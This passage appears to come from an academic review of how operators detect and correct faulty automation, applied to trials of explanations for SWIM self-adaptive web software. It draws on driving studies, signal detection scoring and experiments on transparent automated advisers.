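The benefit is well supported, but the two harms are less certain. The tests for harm were one-sided, and neither result would be significant at the 5% level in the more usual two-sided test. Rank correlations also show only how consistent an effect is, so a correlation of −0.34 could mean that people took either two seconds or two minutes longer to recover.

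The awareness result is also weakened by the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel object to. The analysis combined scores from SAGAT and questionnaires with failures to respond and cases of people following wrong advice, and counted these failures and cases as signs of lost awareness.

The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also recommends or takes an action. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and manual performance after a failure was −0.90. That correlation appears to come from only two of the six, both by the Berlin group that ran the AutoCAMS trials. The finding matters for self-adaptive software, which takes actions as well as analysing information, but it needs support from other laboratories and tasks.

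Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their own experiment, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures at different degrees of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and they found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure.

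Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failure was in the plant when it should have been in the automation. A valve failed to close, while the software guiding crews through their procedures kept working. More help from working software could reasonably make a plant fault easier to manage. They also object that the awareness questionnaire asked which plant measurements were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test whether better performance in normal running came with worse performance during failures. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

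They also object that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. Each crew faced a valve that stayed open in all four scenarios, so after the first scenario they had good reason to expect another failure. If the out-of-the-loop problem mainly affects the first failure, this design would tend to hide it.

The objection about the valve is the most important one for SWIM. The nuclear crews resembled operators whose adaptation software is working properly when a server breaks, whereas a stuck sensor gives the software false readings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether professionals would miss a stuck sensor. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work with trained operators. The laboratory results are reason enough to expect slow detection, but not to estimate the delay.

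### Looking, noticing and acting

The clearest evidence that people can look at a hazard and still not act comes from driving. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track. After half an hour, the car in front swerved to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane, about three seconds ahead. The test car gave no warning and did not brake. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking towards it.

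Reminders kept drivers watching the road and holding the wheel, but nine of the 30 who were required to hold the wheel still crashed. Sixty of the 76 drivers had also received training that covered obstacles the car wouldn't detect. Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the object, or had realised too late that it wouldn't.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos and timed each driver's responses separately. They took a change of expression, gaze or posture as the first sign of surprise, then noted when the driver touched the wheel and when the driver began to steer. After the drive, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. The table gives the median time between each response and reaching the object.

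| Response | 46 high-trust drivers | 26 low-trust drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.57 seconds | 7.34 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel (drivers not already holding it) | 1.23 seconds | 2.40 seconds |
| Steering | 1.10 seconds | 1.91 seconds |

The high-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time as the other group but steered significantly later. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and about half of them never began to steer. Timing only the first sign of noticing would have missed the difference between the groups.

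Pipkorn and colleagues also had to handle censoring. If a driver never showed surprise, never touched the wheel or never steered, they set the time of that missing response to the moment the car reached the object. They then compared the groups by rank, which kept drivers who never responded in the analysis by placing them last.

Even with video, it was uncertain when timing should start. The object first came into view briefly on a bend, before the car in front hid it again. Victor and colleagues estimated that this happened 14 seconds before the driver's car reached the object, while Pipkorn and colleagues estimated about 11. The difference of about 3 seconds is roughly as long as drivers had to act once the object reappeared.

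The link with trust is weaker than it appears in the table, because drivers rated their trust after they had crashed or steered clear. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag may report high trust partly to explain why they did nothing. All the drivers were Volvo employees on an empty track, and some realised that the object was probably harmless. In one group of 16, five hit the bag, and two of them said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene. Those two had noticed the object, so their collisions were not failures of detection.

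The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also timed drivers' first look at a hazard separately from their first relevant manoeuvre. Drivers made the manoeuvre significantly later with partial automation than in manual driving. The time of the first look differed in only one comparison, which the researchers suspect was a chance result.

A person can take time to act even after deciding to. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* identifies "hands-on time" as a separate part of a driver's reaction to a malfunction. In one of its scenarios, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 participants failed to override the braking with the accelerator. The equivalent in SWIM is the time an operator spends finding the switch to manual control. That time depends on the screen layout rather than on any explanation.

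A SWIM trial can record the same stages by logging when operators first open a graph that contradicts the explanation, when they first say or signal that something is wrong, and when they first act against the fault. The trial needs a separate score for whether that action was correct. Suppose operators with explanations open the request-rate graph after 60 seconds and switch to manual control after 200, while operators without explanations do so after 90 and 140 seconds. The explanations would have led operators to the evidence sooner, but then led them to wait for the software to correct itself.

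## Scoring the quality of an intervention

An operator who switches SWIM to manual control within a minute has reacted quickly but may have overridden a sound adaptation. Even when the adaptation is faulty, the operator may blame the wrong component or choose a fix that slows the site further. A trial of explanations therefore has to score how well operators choose which adaptations to override and how much their corrections help, as well as how quickly they react.

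### Four possible outcomes

Each adaptation is either faulty or sound, and the operator either overrides it or leaves it alone.

| | Operator overrides it | Operator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty adaptation | Hit | Miss |
| Sound adaptation | False intervention | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate $H$ is the share of faulty adaptations that operators override. The false-intervention rate $F$ is the share of sound adaptations that they override. Signal detection theory, which is also behind the scoring of SACRI in nuclear control rooms, assumes that every adaptation gives the operator some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty adaptations give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The operator intervenes when the evidence passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the operator:

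$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.7) \approx 0.52$ and $z(0.1) \approx -1.28$. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who overrides faulty and sound adaptations equally often. The response criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. An operator with a high $c$ wants a lot of evidence before intervening, and so overrides both faulty and sound adaptations less often.

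An example in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, shows why the percentage of correct decisions can't replace these numbers. In a memory test for faces, one person gets 84% of answers right and another gets 74%. The second person recognises 98% of the faces seen earlier, but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Both have a $d'$ of 2.0, so their memories are equally good, and the second person scores lower because they say yes more readily.

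### Four explanations compared

Suppose a trial with SWIM compares three kinds of message with no explanation. The informative message adds the age of the sensor reading and the current request rate. The alarming message adds a warning to every adaptation, and the reassuring message adds that all checks have passed. The results are invented.

| Condition | Hit rate | False-intervention rate | d′ | c | Correct decisions if 1 adaptation in 20 is faulty |
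|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 88% |
| Informative | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 89% |
| Alarming | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 78% |
| Reassuring | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 93% |

Only the informative message clearly helps operators tell faulty adaptations from sound ones. Operators catch just as many faults with the alarming message, so the two messages would score equally in a trial that measured only responses to injected faults. But operators who read the alarming message also override more than twice as many sound adaptations, and their $d'$ is about the same as with no explanation. The reassuring message mostly makes operators intervene less. It has the highest percentage of correct decisions because sound adaptations are so common, but an operator who never intervened would be correct even more often, 95% of the time.

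Published values of $c$ may not be directly comparable with these, because researchers define hits differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. Scored this way, operators without explanations have a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50. Their $d'$ is still 1.28, but $c$ becomes −0.64, and "more liberal" responding would mean fewer interventions instead of more. Some sources also leave out the minus sign in the formula for $c$, as OECS does in its tables.

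### Where the formulas strain

An operator who catches every fault has a hit rate of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for scoring how well people check AI-assisted work. Researchers add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, and correct the false-intervention rate the same way. Catching four faults out of four then counts as 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90.

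When scores are close to perfect, the correction can produce much of the result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, rather than people, check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. When the reviews carried no restaurant names, a detailed account of the steps behind the recommendation raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. The criterion $c$ fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while $d'$ changed little. Misses also fell, from about 4 in 285 judgments to none. Because $z$ changes steeply near 1, those four misses account for more than half of the shift in $c$. The rise in false alarms is much firmer evidence than the shift in $c$ that the detailed accounts biased the models toward reporting violations.

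Testing each operator on only a few faults causes a related problem. If each SWIM operator faces four faults, one who catches two has a corrected hit rate of 0.5, and one who catches three has a corrected hit rate of 0.7. Catching one more fault by luck therefore changes $d'$ by as much as the informative message did.

A first failure happens only once per person, so researchers can't calculate an individual $d'$ for it. They can pool answers across a group, but pooling can lower $d'$. Pooling the answers of the two people in the memory test, for example, gives joint rates of 0.91 and 0.33 and a $d'$ of 1.78, although each of them has 2.0. An explanation that made some operators bold and others timid would therefore seem to harm discrimination even if each operator's $d'$ stayed the same. Multilevel models, which Samara's tutorial *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic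 judgments* covers, can estimate differences between people and between conditions together, but they still need several faults per operator to separate the people reliably.

Even the combined comparison would need about 110 operators per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between no explanation and the informative message, assuming one first failure and ten sound adaptations per operator.

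Supervision also has no obvious trials to count, so Wickens and Kessel divided the time without a change into six-second intervals. The interval length affects the score. Over an hour without faults, a SWIM operator who catches half the faults at other times and makes three false interventions has a false-intervention rate of 3 in 12 and a $d'$ of 0.67 if the intervals are five minutes long. With one-minute intervals, the same behaviour gives a rate of 3 in 60 and a $d'$ of 1.64.

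Adaptations are a more natural unit than minutes, since the operator can accept or reject each one. But a stuck sensor can cause five wrong removals in a row, and an operator who believes the first explanation will probably believe the rest, so counting five misses would exaggerate the evidence. It is better to count the whole episode as one fault and match it with a sound episode of the same length and number of adaptations. The number of false interventions per hour is also worth reporting, because it doesn't depend on how researchers divide the time.

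The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers can test this by asking operators how sure they are that each adaptation is faulty, then plotting the hit rate against the false-intervention rate at each level of confidence. The area under this curve measures discriminability with fewer assumptions. But asking for a rating every time would make operators examine adaptations they would otherwise have ignored.

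Another option is $A'$, the sensitivity score used with SACRI, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies to explanations of recommendations. It needs no correction for a hit rate of 1. For the four conditions above, it gives 0.81, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.78, so the informative message still has the highest score. However, OECS cautions that any score based on a single pair of rates rests on assumptions about how people decide, even if researchers describe it as theory-free.

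### Signal detection as an account of oversight

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a general framework for studying how people oversee AI in high-risk work. It argues that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity or response bias. An explanation could therefore help people see errors, or only change how willing they are to report them.

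Their account covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can judge which outputs were unfair and count hits. For a wrongly weighted goal in SWIM, the standard would be the response-time limit in the operator's instructions.

Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, tested how people detect unfairness in decisions made by other people. Participants learned a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then reviewed many decisions and flagged those that might be biased. Earlier research had mostly shown people a few scenarios, often only one, and had rarely included fair decisions, so it could not separate sensitivity from response bias. In the new studies, whether a decision harmed the employee had a small effect on sensitivity and a large one on response bias. If this carries over to SWIM, operators may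 be more inclined to suspect a server removal, which could hurt users, than an unnecessary server addition, which only wastes money. A trial should then include both faulty and sound examples of server removals and additions.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) builds directly on the 2024 framework. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme, with or without advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people working alone, those who received a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also received an explanation had a criterion 0.34 lower. Neither overall accuracy nor $d'$ differed significantly. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge didn't predict their criterion.

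The result supports measuring $c$ as well as accuracy, but we can learn little from it about catching faulty automation. The signal in this experiment was a theme among the words, whereas in SWIM it is an error by the software. A lower criterion meant that people were more willing to say the theme was present, whether or not the AI was right. Each person had only ten test puzzles, so the experiment could also have missed a modest change in $d'$.

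*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) extends the account from detecting errors to acting on them. It describes overseers as gathering evidence until it warrants an intervention, which fits an operator watching a slowly developing server problem better than a single yes-or-no judgment does. To monitor successfully, overseers must have the information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, they also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible and addresses the risk. If an operator correctly judges an adaptation faulty but has no permission to suspend the software, the four-way table would record a miss that better explanations could not have prevented.

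Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Oversight is not easy to test against either definition. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) points out that checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments in all the settings where people oversee AI would take a great deal of effort.

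### Diagnosis

An operator can override a faulty adaptation for a bad reason. Someone who distrusts every server removal will reject one caused by a stuck sensor, but may then look for the fault in the network. Chen and colleagues recorded "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects the faulty recommendation and names the requirement it breaks. The models did so in 98.1% of their hits. In a SWIM trial, researchers could ask operators after each intervention which component they believed had failed, and score only the first answer.

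Manzey and colleagues inferred the operator's diagnosis from their actions, which avoids asking an extra question. In their AutoCAMS trials, a diagnosis counted as correct only if the first repair order was correct, so operators could not score by trying repairs until one worked. SWIM's controls reveal less about the diagnosis, because an operator who switches to manual might suspect any of several faults.

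Records of what operators checked cannot replace a diagnosis. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

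### Grading the correction

Researchers in automated driving have developed detailed ways to score how well a person takes over. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which drivers with more time took over later but more smoothly. To combine such results, the paper uses trained raters, who watch a video and give a score from 1 (perfect) to 10 (uncontrollable).

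The raters first check for a collision or loss of control, which scores 10. If neither happened, they look for danger to the driver or others, which scores 7 to 9, and then for driving errors, such as braking too hard, too weakly, too late or not at all, which score 4 to 6. Small imprecisions, such as hesitating over the controls, score 2 or 3. An adapted scale for the stuck sensor might look like this.

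| Score | What the rater looks for in SWIM |
|---|---|
| 10 | The site stops responding |
| 7–9 | Pages load far too slowly, or the operator avoids this only with a drastic emergency measure |
| 4–6 | The operator adds too few servers, adds far too many, acts late, or leaves the software free to undo the correction |
| 2–3 | The operator hesitates or briefly uses the wrong control, with little effect |
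| 1 | The operator switches to manual, lowers the dimmer and restores the right number of servers |

The driving scale rates the whole situation, including the vehicle, so hard braking counts as an error even if the driver had no choice. That is reasonable for comparing two groups who face the same fault, but it would be unfair for grading an individual operator. Naujoks and colleagues consider the raters' freedom of judgment an advantage because it lets them adapt to each scenario. In a trial of explanations, however, raters shouldn't know which group an operator belongs to, so the recording would have to hide the explanations.

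Logged measures avoid some of this subjectivity. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) recorded drivers' speeds and the size and variability of their steering movements separately from their response times. The nearest equivalent in SWIM is overshoot, which is a risk because a new server takes 60 seconds to start. Suppose the software has cut the number of servers from ten to eight, and ten would be enough. An impatient operator orders two more every 20 seconds until pages load faster, and has ordered six before the first pair starts. The site ends up with 14 servers, an overshoot of four.

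Process-control experiments measure how long the plant stays outside its limits. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, oxygen was out of range for an average of 143 seconds when the aid only diagnosed the fault, and 103 seconds when it also carried out the repair. Some of that gain came from the software, because the aid that carried out the repair was the only one that helped control the oxygen. Time outside limits therefore reflects the combined performance of the operator and the automation. Isolating the effect of explanations on SWIM operators requires the software to behave identically in every condition.

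The duration also leaves out how bad the problem was. If pages take 1 second for 200 seconds, the site spends twice as long above the 0.75-second limit as one where pages take 3 seconds for 100 seconds, but its users suffer less. Researchers can include severity by adding up the excess over time:

$$E = \int \max(0,\; r(t) - 0.75)\,dt$$

where $r(t)$ is the true response time. The milder problem scores 50 and the more severe one 225.

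### Harm avoided

A low score for harm may only mean that traffic happened to fall soon after the fault. A fairer test is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. In a real control room nobody can know this, but SWIM can replay the same traffic and the same fault without the operator. Researchers can also run the best response they can find, and calculate

$$A = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{operator}}}{L_0 - L_{\text{best}}}$$

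where $L_0$ is the loss without intervention, $L_{\text{operator}}$ is the loss with the operator's actions, and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the loss with the best response. A score of 1 equals the best response, 0 is no better than doing nothing, and a negative score means that the operator made matters worse.

Suppose the loss is the number of pages that load too slowly in ten minutes, which is 40,000 without intervention and 4,000 with the best response. An operator who switches to manual and adds servers reduces it to 10,000 and scores 0.83. A second operator detects the fault just as quickly as the first but only reverses the last server removal, and the software soon removes the server again. The result is 38,000 slow pages and a score of 0.06. A third takes manual control but raises the dimmer by mistake, causing 46,000 slow pages and a score of −0.17.

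Measuring only one kind of loss can hide a bad trade-off. For example, an operator who rented every available server would score very well on avoiding slow pages, but at enormous cost. Researchers can detect this with the combined score from Feit and colleagues, as long as they calculate it from the true response times.

Evaluators also have to report harm avoided alongside the diagnosis score, because an operator who switches to manual on a hunch can prevent as much harm as one who understood the sensor problem. The difference in their understanding may affect the outcome only when the next fault occurs.

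### When misses and false interventions cost different amounts

For sound adaptations the same replay shows what a false intervention costs, for instance in server rent or lost revenue. With both costs known, researchers can calculate the average cost per adaptation,

$$\text{cost} = p\,C_M(1 - H) + (1 - p)\,C_F\,F$$

where $p$ is the proportion of adaptations that are faulty, $C_M$ is the cost of a miss and $C_F$ is the cost of a false intervention. The table applies this to the four invented conditions for 1,000 adaptations, 50 of them faulty, with a false intervention costing one unit.

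| Condition | Misses | False interventions | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 25 | 95 | 120 | 220 | 595 |
| Informative | 15 | 95 | 110 | 170 | 395 |
| Alarming | 15 | 209 | 224 | 284 | 509 |
| Reassuring | 35 | 38 | 73 | 213 | 738 |

The reassuring message results in the least expected harm when a miss is less than about three times as harmful as a false intervention, even though it has the lowest $d'$. Above that ratio, the informative message is best. If designers can't produce an informative message, the choice is more sensitive to the ratio. Reassurance is best below 5.7, no explanation is best between 5.7 and 11.4, and the alarming message is best above 11.4. Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation for their AI overseers, with equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, and found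 that the detailed accounts were worthwhile only if a missed error was about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The proportion of faults matters as much as the costs. In a trial where half the adaptations were faulty and both mistakes cost the same, the reassuring message would come last instead of first. Researchers can put a realistic value of $p$ into the formula afterwards, but that doesn't fully solve the problem, because operators should also behave differently when faults are common. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold as a ratio. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it is

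$$\beta^* = \frac{1 - p}{p} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

and the operator should intervene when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a faulty adaptation as from a sound one. With equally wide bell curves, the matching criterion is $c = \ln(\beta^*)/d'$.

Operators without explanations have a $d'$ of 1.28 and a $c$ of 0.64. If a miss is five times as bad as a false intervention and one adaptation in 20 is faulty, the best $c$ is 1.04, so these operators intervene too readily. If instead half are faulty, the best $c$ is −1.26, and the same operators intervene far too rarely. Sensible operators in a trial full of faults would learn to intervene often, and their hit and false-intervention rates would poorly predict their rates on a normal shift. Keeping faults rare avoids this but makes sessions long, since four faults at a rate of one in 20 require 80 adaptations per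 operator.

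## Explained recommendations and the rejection of wrong ones

When an operator has to approve each adaptation, the website doesn't change until the operator accepts or rejects it. Researchers have studied similar decisions using an automated adviser that recommends an action and is sometimes wrong. A participant can judge a hundred or more recommendations in one session, which is enough to estimate how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

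In most of these experiments, greater transparency led people to accept correct advice more often but didn't help them reject wrong advice. If the same held for SWIM, explanations would lead operators to accept more sound adaptations without helping them catch faulty ones. The terms "correct acceptance" and "correct rejection" are clearer than "hit", which researchers define in different ways.

### Choosing between two vehicles

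Much of the evidence comes from a task used at the University of Western Australia, in which participants choose one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others can discover them. The weights of these criteria vary by mission, and conditions such as rain or traffic on a vehicle's path change its figures. An adviser called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or chooses Plan B.

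Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision and the vehicles are otherwise equal. Vehicle 2 needs 26 minutes. Vehicle 1 would need only 20, but a thunderstorm on its path adds 14, for a total of 34. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it wrongly proposes vehicle 1. If it includes the storm but adds only 10 minutes, it underestimates vehicle 1's time but still correctly proposes vehicle 2. Researchers include some of these harmless errors so that participants can't simply reject every plan with a visible mistake.

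The displays loosely follow a U.S. Army Research Laboratory model from 2014. Its three levels cover the automation's goals and proposed action, its reasoning, and its projected outcomes with their uncertainty. The table shows how each level usually appears in the vehicle task and how it might appear when SWIM's software needs approval to remove a server.

| Transparency | Vehicle display | Possible SWIM display |
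|---|---|---|
| Low | The weight of each criterion | The weights on satisfaction, revenue and cost |
| Medium | Also each vehicle's final score on each criterion | Also the predicted response time and cost with and without the server |
| High | Also the conditions included in each score and how much each one changed it | Also the readings and the estimate of server capacity behind each prediction |

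With high transparency, a participant can notice that the adviser's graph omits a storm by comparing it with the map, which shows one on the path, whereas with low transparency the participant has to work out the answer alone. The meaning of these labels varies between fields. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, for example, high transparency means showing an estimate of the automation's confidence in its advice.

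### More correct acceptances, no more correct rejections

In an early study, Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that transparency helped people reject an agent's bad advice. A review by van de Merwe and colleagues also describes early work in which people got better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Mercado's team also showed people what was uncertain about the situation, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. This may have given them a more specific reason to doubt a plan than a display of the agent's calculations would.

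Later experiments mostly found only half of this benefit. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared medium with high transparency, giving 193 people 120 missions each. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared low with high transparency across 200 missions, with 131 students. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) made the same low–high comparison in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students.

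| Study | How often the advice was correct | Correct acceptance with more transparency | Correct rejection with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | At least 65% or 90% | Rose from 88% to 94% | No significant change |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 75% | Rose | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 80% | Rose from 88% to 92% | No significant change |
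| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 80% | Rose | No significant change |

Gegoff's team used a stricter standard for correct acceptance, because participants also had to say whether the adviser's information was accurate. The 94% therefore partly reflects whether participants understood why the plan was acceptable. The 65% and 90% likewise count only missions on which the adviser gave both accurate information and the better plan.

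Tatasciore and colleagues also combined the results of six experiments that used this task, including their own two. On average, high transparency made correct decisions faster, reduced workload and raised trust. It also improved $d'$, but only because people accepted more correct advice. They didn't get better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the adviser. A higher $d'$ in a trial with SWIM could similarly mean only that operators refuse fewer sound adaptations, so researchers need to report $d'$ together with the rates at which operators accept sound adaptations and reject faulty ones.

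The six experiments come from one research group and use nearly the same task. They also don't settle whether transparency can do harm. In a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite, transparency reduced both correct rejection and $d'$.

An explanation may change many individual decisions without changing how often participants correctly reject wrong recommendations. When the adviser is wrong, its graph may reveal the error to a careful reader but persuade someone else to abandon a correct answer. If these two effects are about equally common, the rate of correct rejection stays the same. When the adviser is right, a participant who has miscalculated a vehicle's travel time can use the graph to find the mistake, which raises correct acceptance.

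Even a small drop in correct rejection could matter for SWIM. Suppose operators judge 1,000 proposed adaptations, 50 of them faulty, and explanations raise correct acceptance from 88% to 92%. Needless refusals would then fall from 114 to 76. But if a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal, a drop of 4 percentage points in correct rejection would cancel the gain. In the first 2025 experiment, each person judged only about ten wrong recommendations per condition, and correct rejection was lower with high transparency than with low, though not significantly. A single nonsignificant result like this doesn't rule out a drop that large.

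### The adviser's track record

People tend to reject too much advice from an unreliable adviser and too little from a reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency would correct both tendencies. They gave participants an adviser whose plan and information were both right on either 65% or 90% of missions.

With the medium display, people were less likely to accept correct plans from the less reliable adviser than from the more reliable one. This difference largely disappeared with the high display, probably because people could judge each plan on its merits instead of relying on the adviser's record. Explanations might similarly help SWIM operators who have become too wary after a week of bad adaptations.

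Transparency didn't correct the second tendency. With the high-transparency display, people rejected 76% of wrong plans from the less reliable adviser but only 65% from the more reliable one. This is modest evidence of a drop, because the published p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give about 0.04) and the overall interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant for correct rejection. People with the more reliable adviser rejected 67% of its wrong plans with the medium-transparency display, so the extra detail seems to have made little difference to them.

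### Confidence ratings, alerts and reminders

If people don't study explanations closely enough to find errors, a warning might show them when to look harder. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft told about half of their participants on each mission whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Advice labeled "highly" confident was right 90% of the time, and advice labeled "somewhat" confident was right 60% of the time.

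When a label showed that the adviser was only somewhat confident, participants took longer and rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice. The two effects roughly cancelled, so participants with confidence labels did no better overall than those without them. High transparency showed participants the calculations they needed to check, but it didn't help them use the warning more selectively.

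Confidence information worked better in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. This would be a poor strategy in the vehicle task, where even the less confident advice was right more often than wrong.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also tested confidence ratings, in a simulation where students steered a ship to avoid a collision. An aid recommended turning left or right, and 8 of its 32 turn recommendations were wrong. Half of the 56 students saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation. They followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, while the other students followed 51%. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the ratings helped.

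The confidence ratings may have been too similar to be useful. On the hardest problems, the aid displayed 65% to 69% confidence and was right 59% of the time. On the easiest, it displayed 75% to 80% confidence and was always right. Students would have had to infer a difference of about forty points in accuracy from a difference of about ten points in displayed confidence.

More direct warnings have not clearly helped either. In *Predicted Failure Alerting In A Supervisory Control Task*, Gutzwiller, Clegg and colleagues (2013) gave operators a second aid that pointed out possible anomalies in automated plans. Some operators had it throughout training and others only after gaining experience. The aid occasionally changed their decisions but didn't improve their ability to reject bad plans. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate received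 a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message didn't improve their accuracy, but greater transparency did.

All of these warnings require a way to detect the problem. A stuck sensor would not lower the confidence that SWIM's software reports, because a steady reading of 0.1 seconds fits the software's model perfectly. A confidence rating could help with uncertain traffic forecasts, but when the sensor is stuck, it would probably make the operator more willing to approve the server removal.

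### When less checking is efficient

Transparency can also reduce how much people check. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify an adviser's recommendation with a calculator, but were charged for using it. When a decision carried a higher financial risk, they checked more and rejected more wrong advice, but reported a higher workload. With greater transparency, they checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They also no longer spent extra time on risky decisions.

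Loft and colleagues consider the reduction in checking a benefit, which it is if the display already provides what people would have learned from the calculator. But people could also have checked less because the adviser looked competent, and overall decision accuracy can't show which reason applies.

A check is worth making when

$$p\,q\,C_M > k$$

where $p$ is the chance that the proposal is faulty, $q$ is the chance that the check would reveal the fault, $C_M$ is the cost of missing it and $k$ is the cost of checking. Suppose one proposal in 20 is faulty, a check reveals 80% of faults and a missed fault costs 20 units. The check is then worth $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 20 = 0.8$ units. An operator who believes that only one proposal in 100 is faulty will value it at 0.16 units, and will skip it if it costs half a unit of time.

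Checking less is efficient if the explanation contains evidence that the proposal is sound, such as agreement between two independent sensors, but complacent if the explanation lowers the operator's estimate of $p$ without such evidence. The stuck sensor is a clear case of complacency, because the software displays the same message whether or not the sensor works. An operator who checks less because of that message will do so for both faulty and sound removals, so a trial has to record checks separately for each.

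The recommendation itself may also reduce scrutiny. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested 142 students on missions with and without a recommendation. Two-thirds of the students also saw the system's scores for each vehicle and had to say whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one, a statistically significant but very small difference. Recommendations still improved the choice of vehicle, from 85% correct to 89%, which was also higher than the 82.5% accuracy of the recommendations alone.

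The extra information improved choices significantly only when a recommendation accompanied it. This is weak evidence that the two work only in combination, because the test for an interaction found no significant effect. Still, the result gives little support for showing SWIM operators the software's analysis and leaving them to propose the adaptation.

### Evidence or a reason to agree

An explanation supplies evidence when the operator can check it against something the same fault hasn't corrupted, such as the map in the vehicle task. This evidence wasn't sufficient in the experiments, where correct rejection didn't rise even though anyone who compared the map with the graph could have seen every error. But without something to check it against, an explanation can give the operator little more than a reason to agree.

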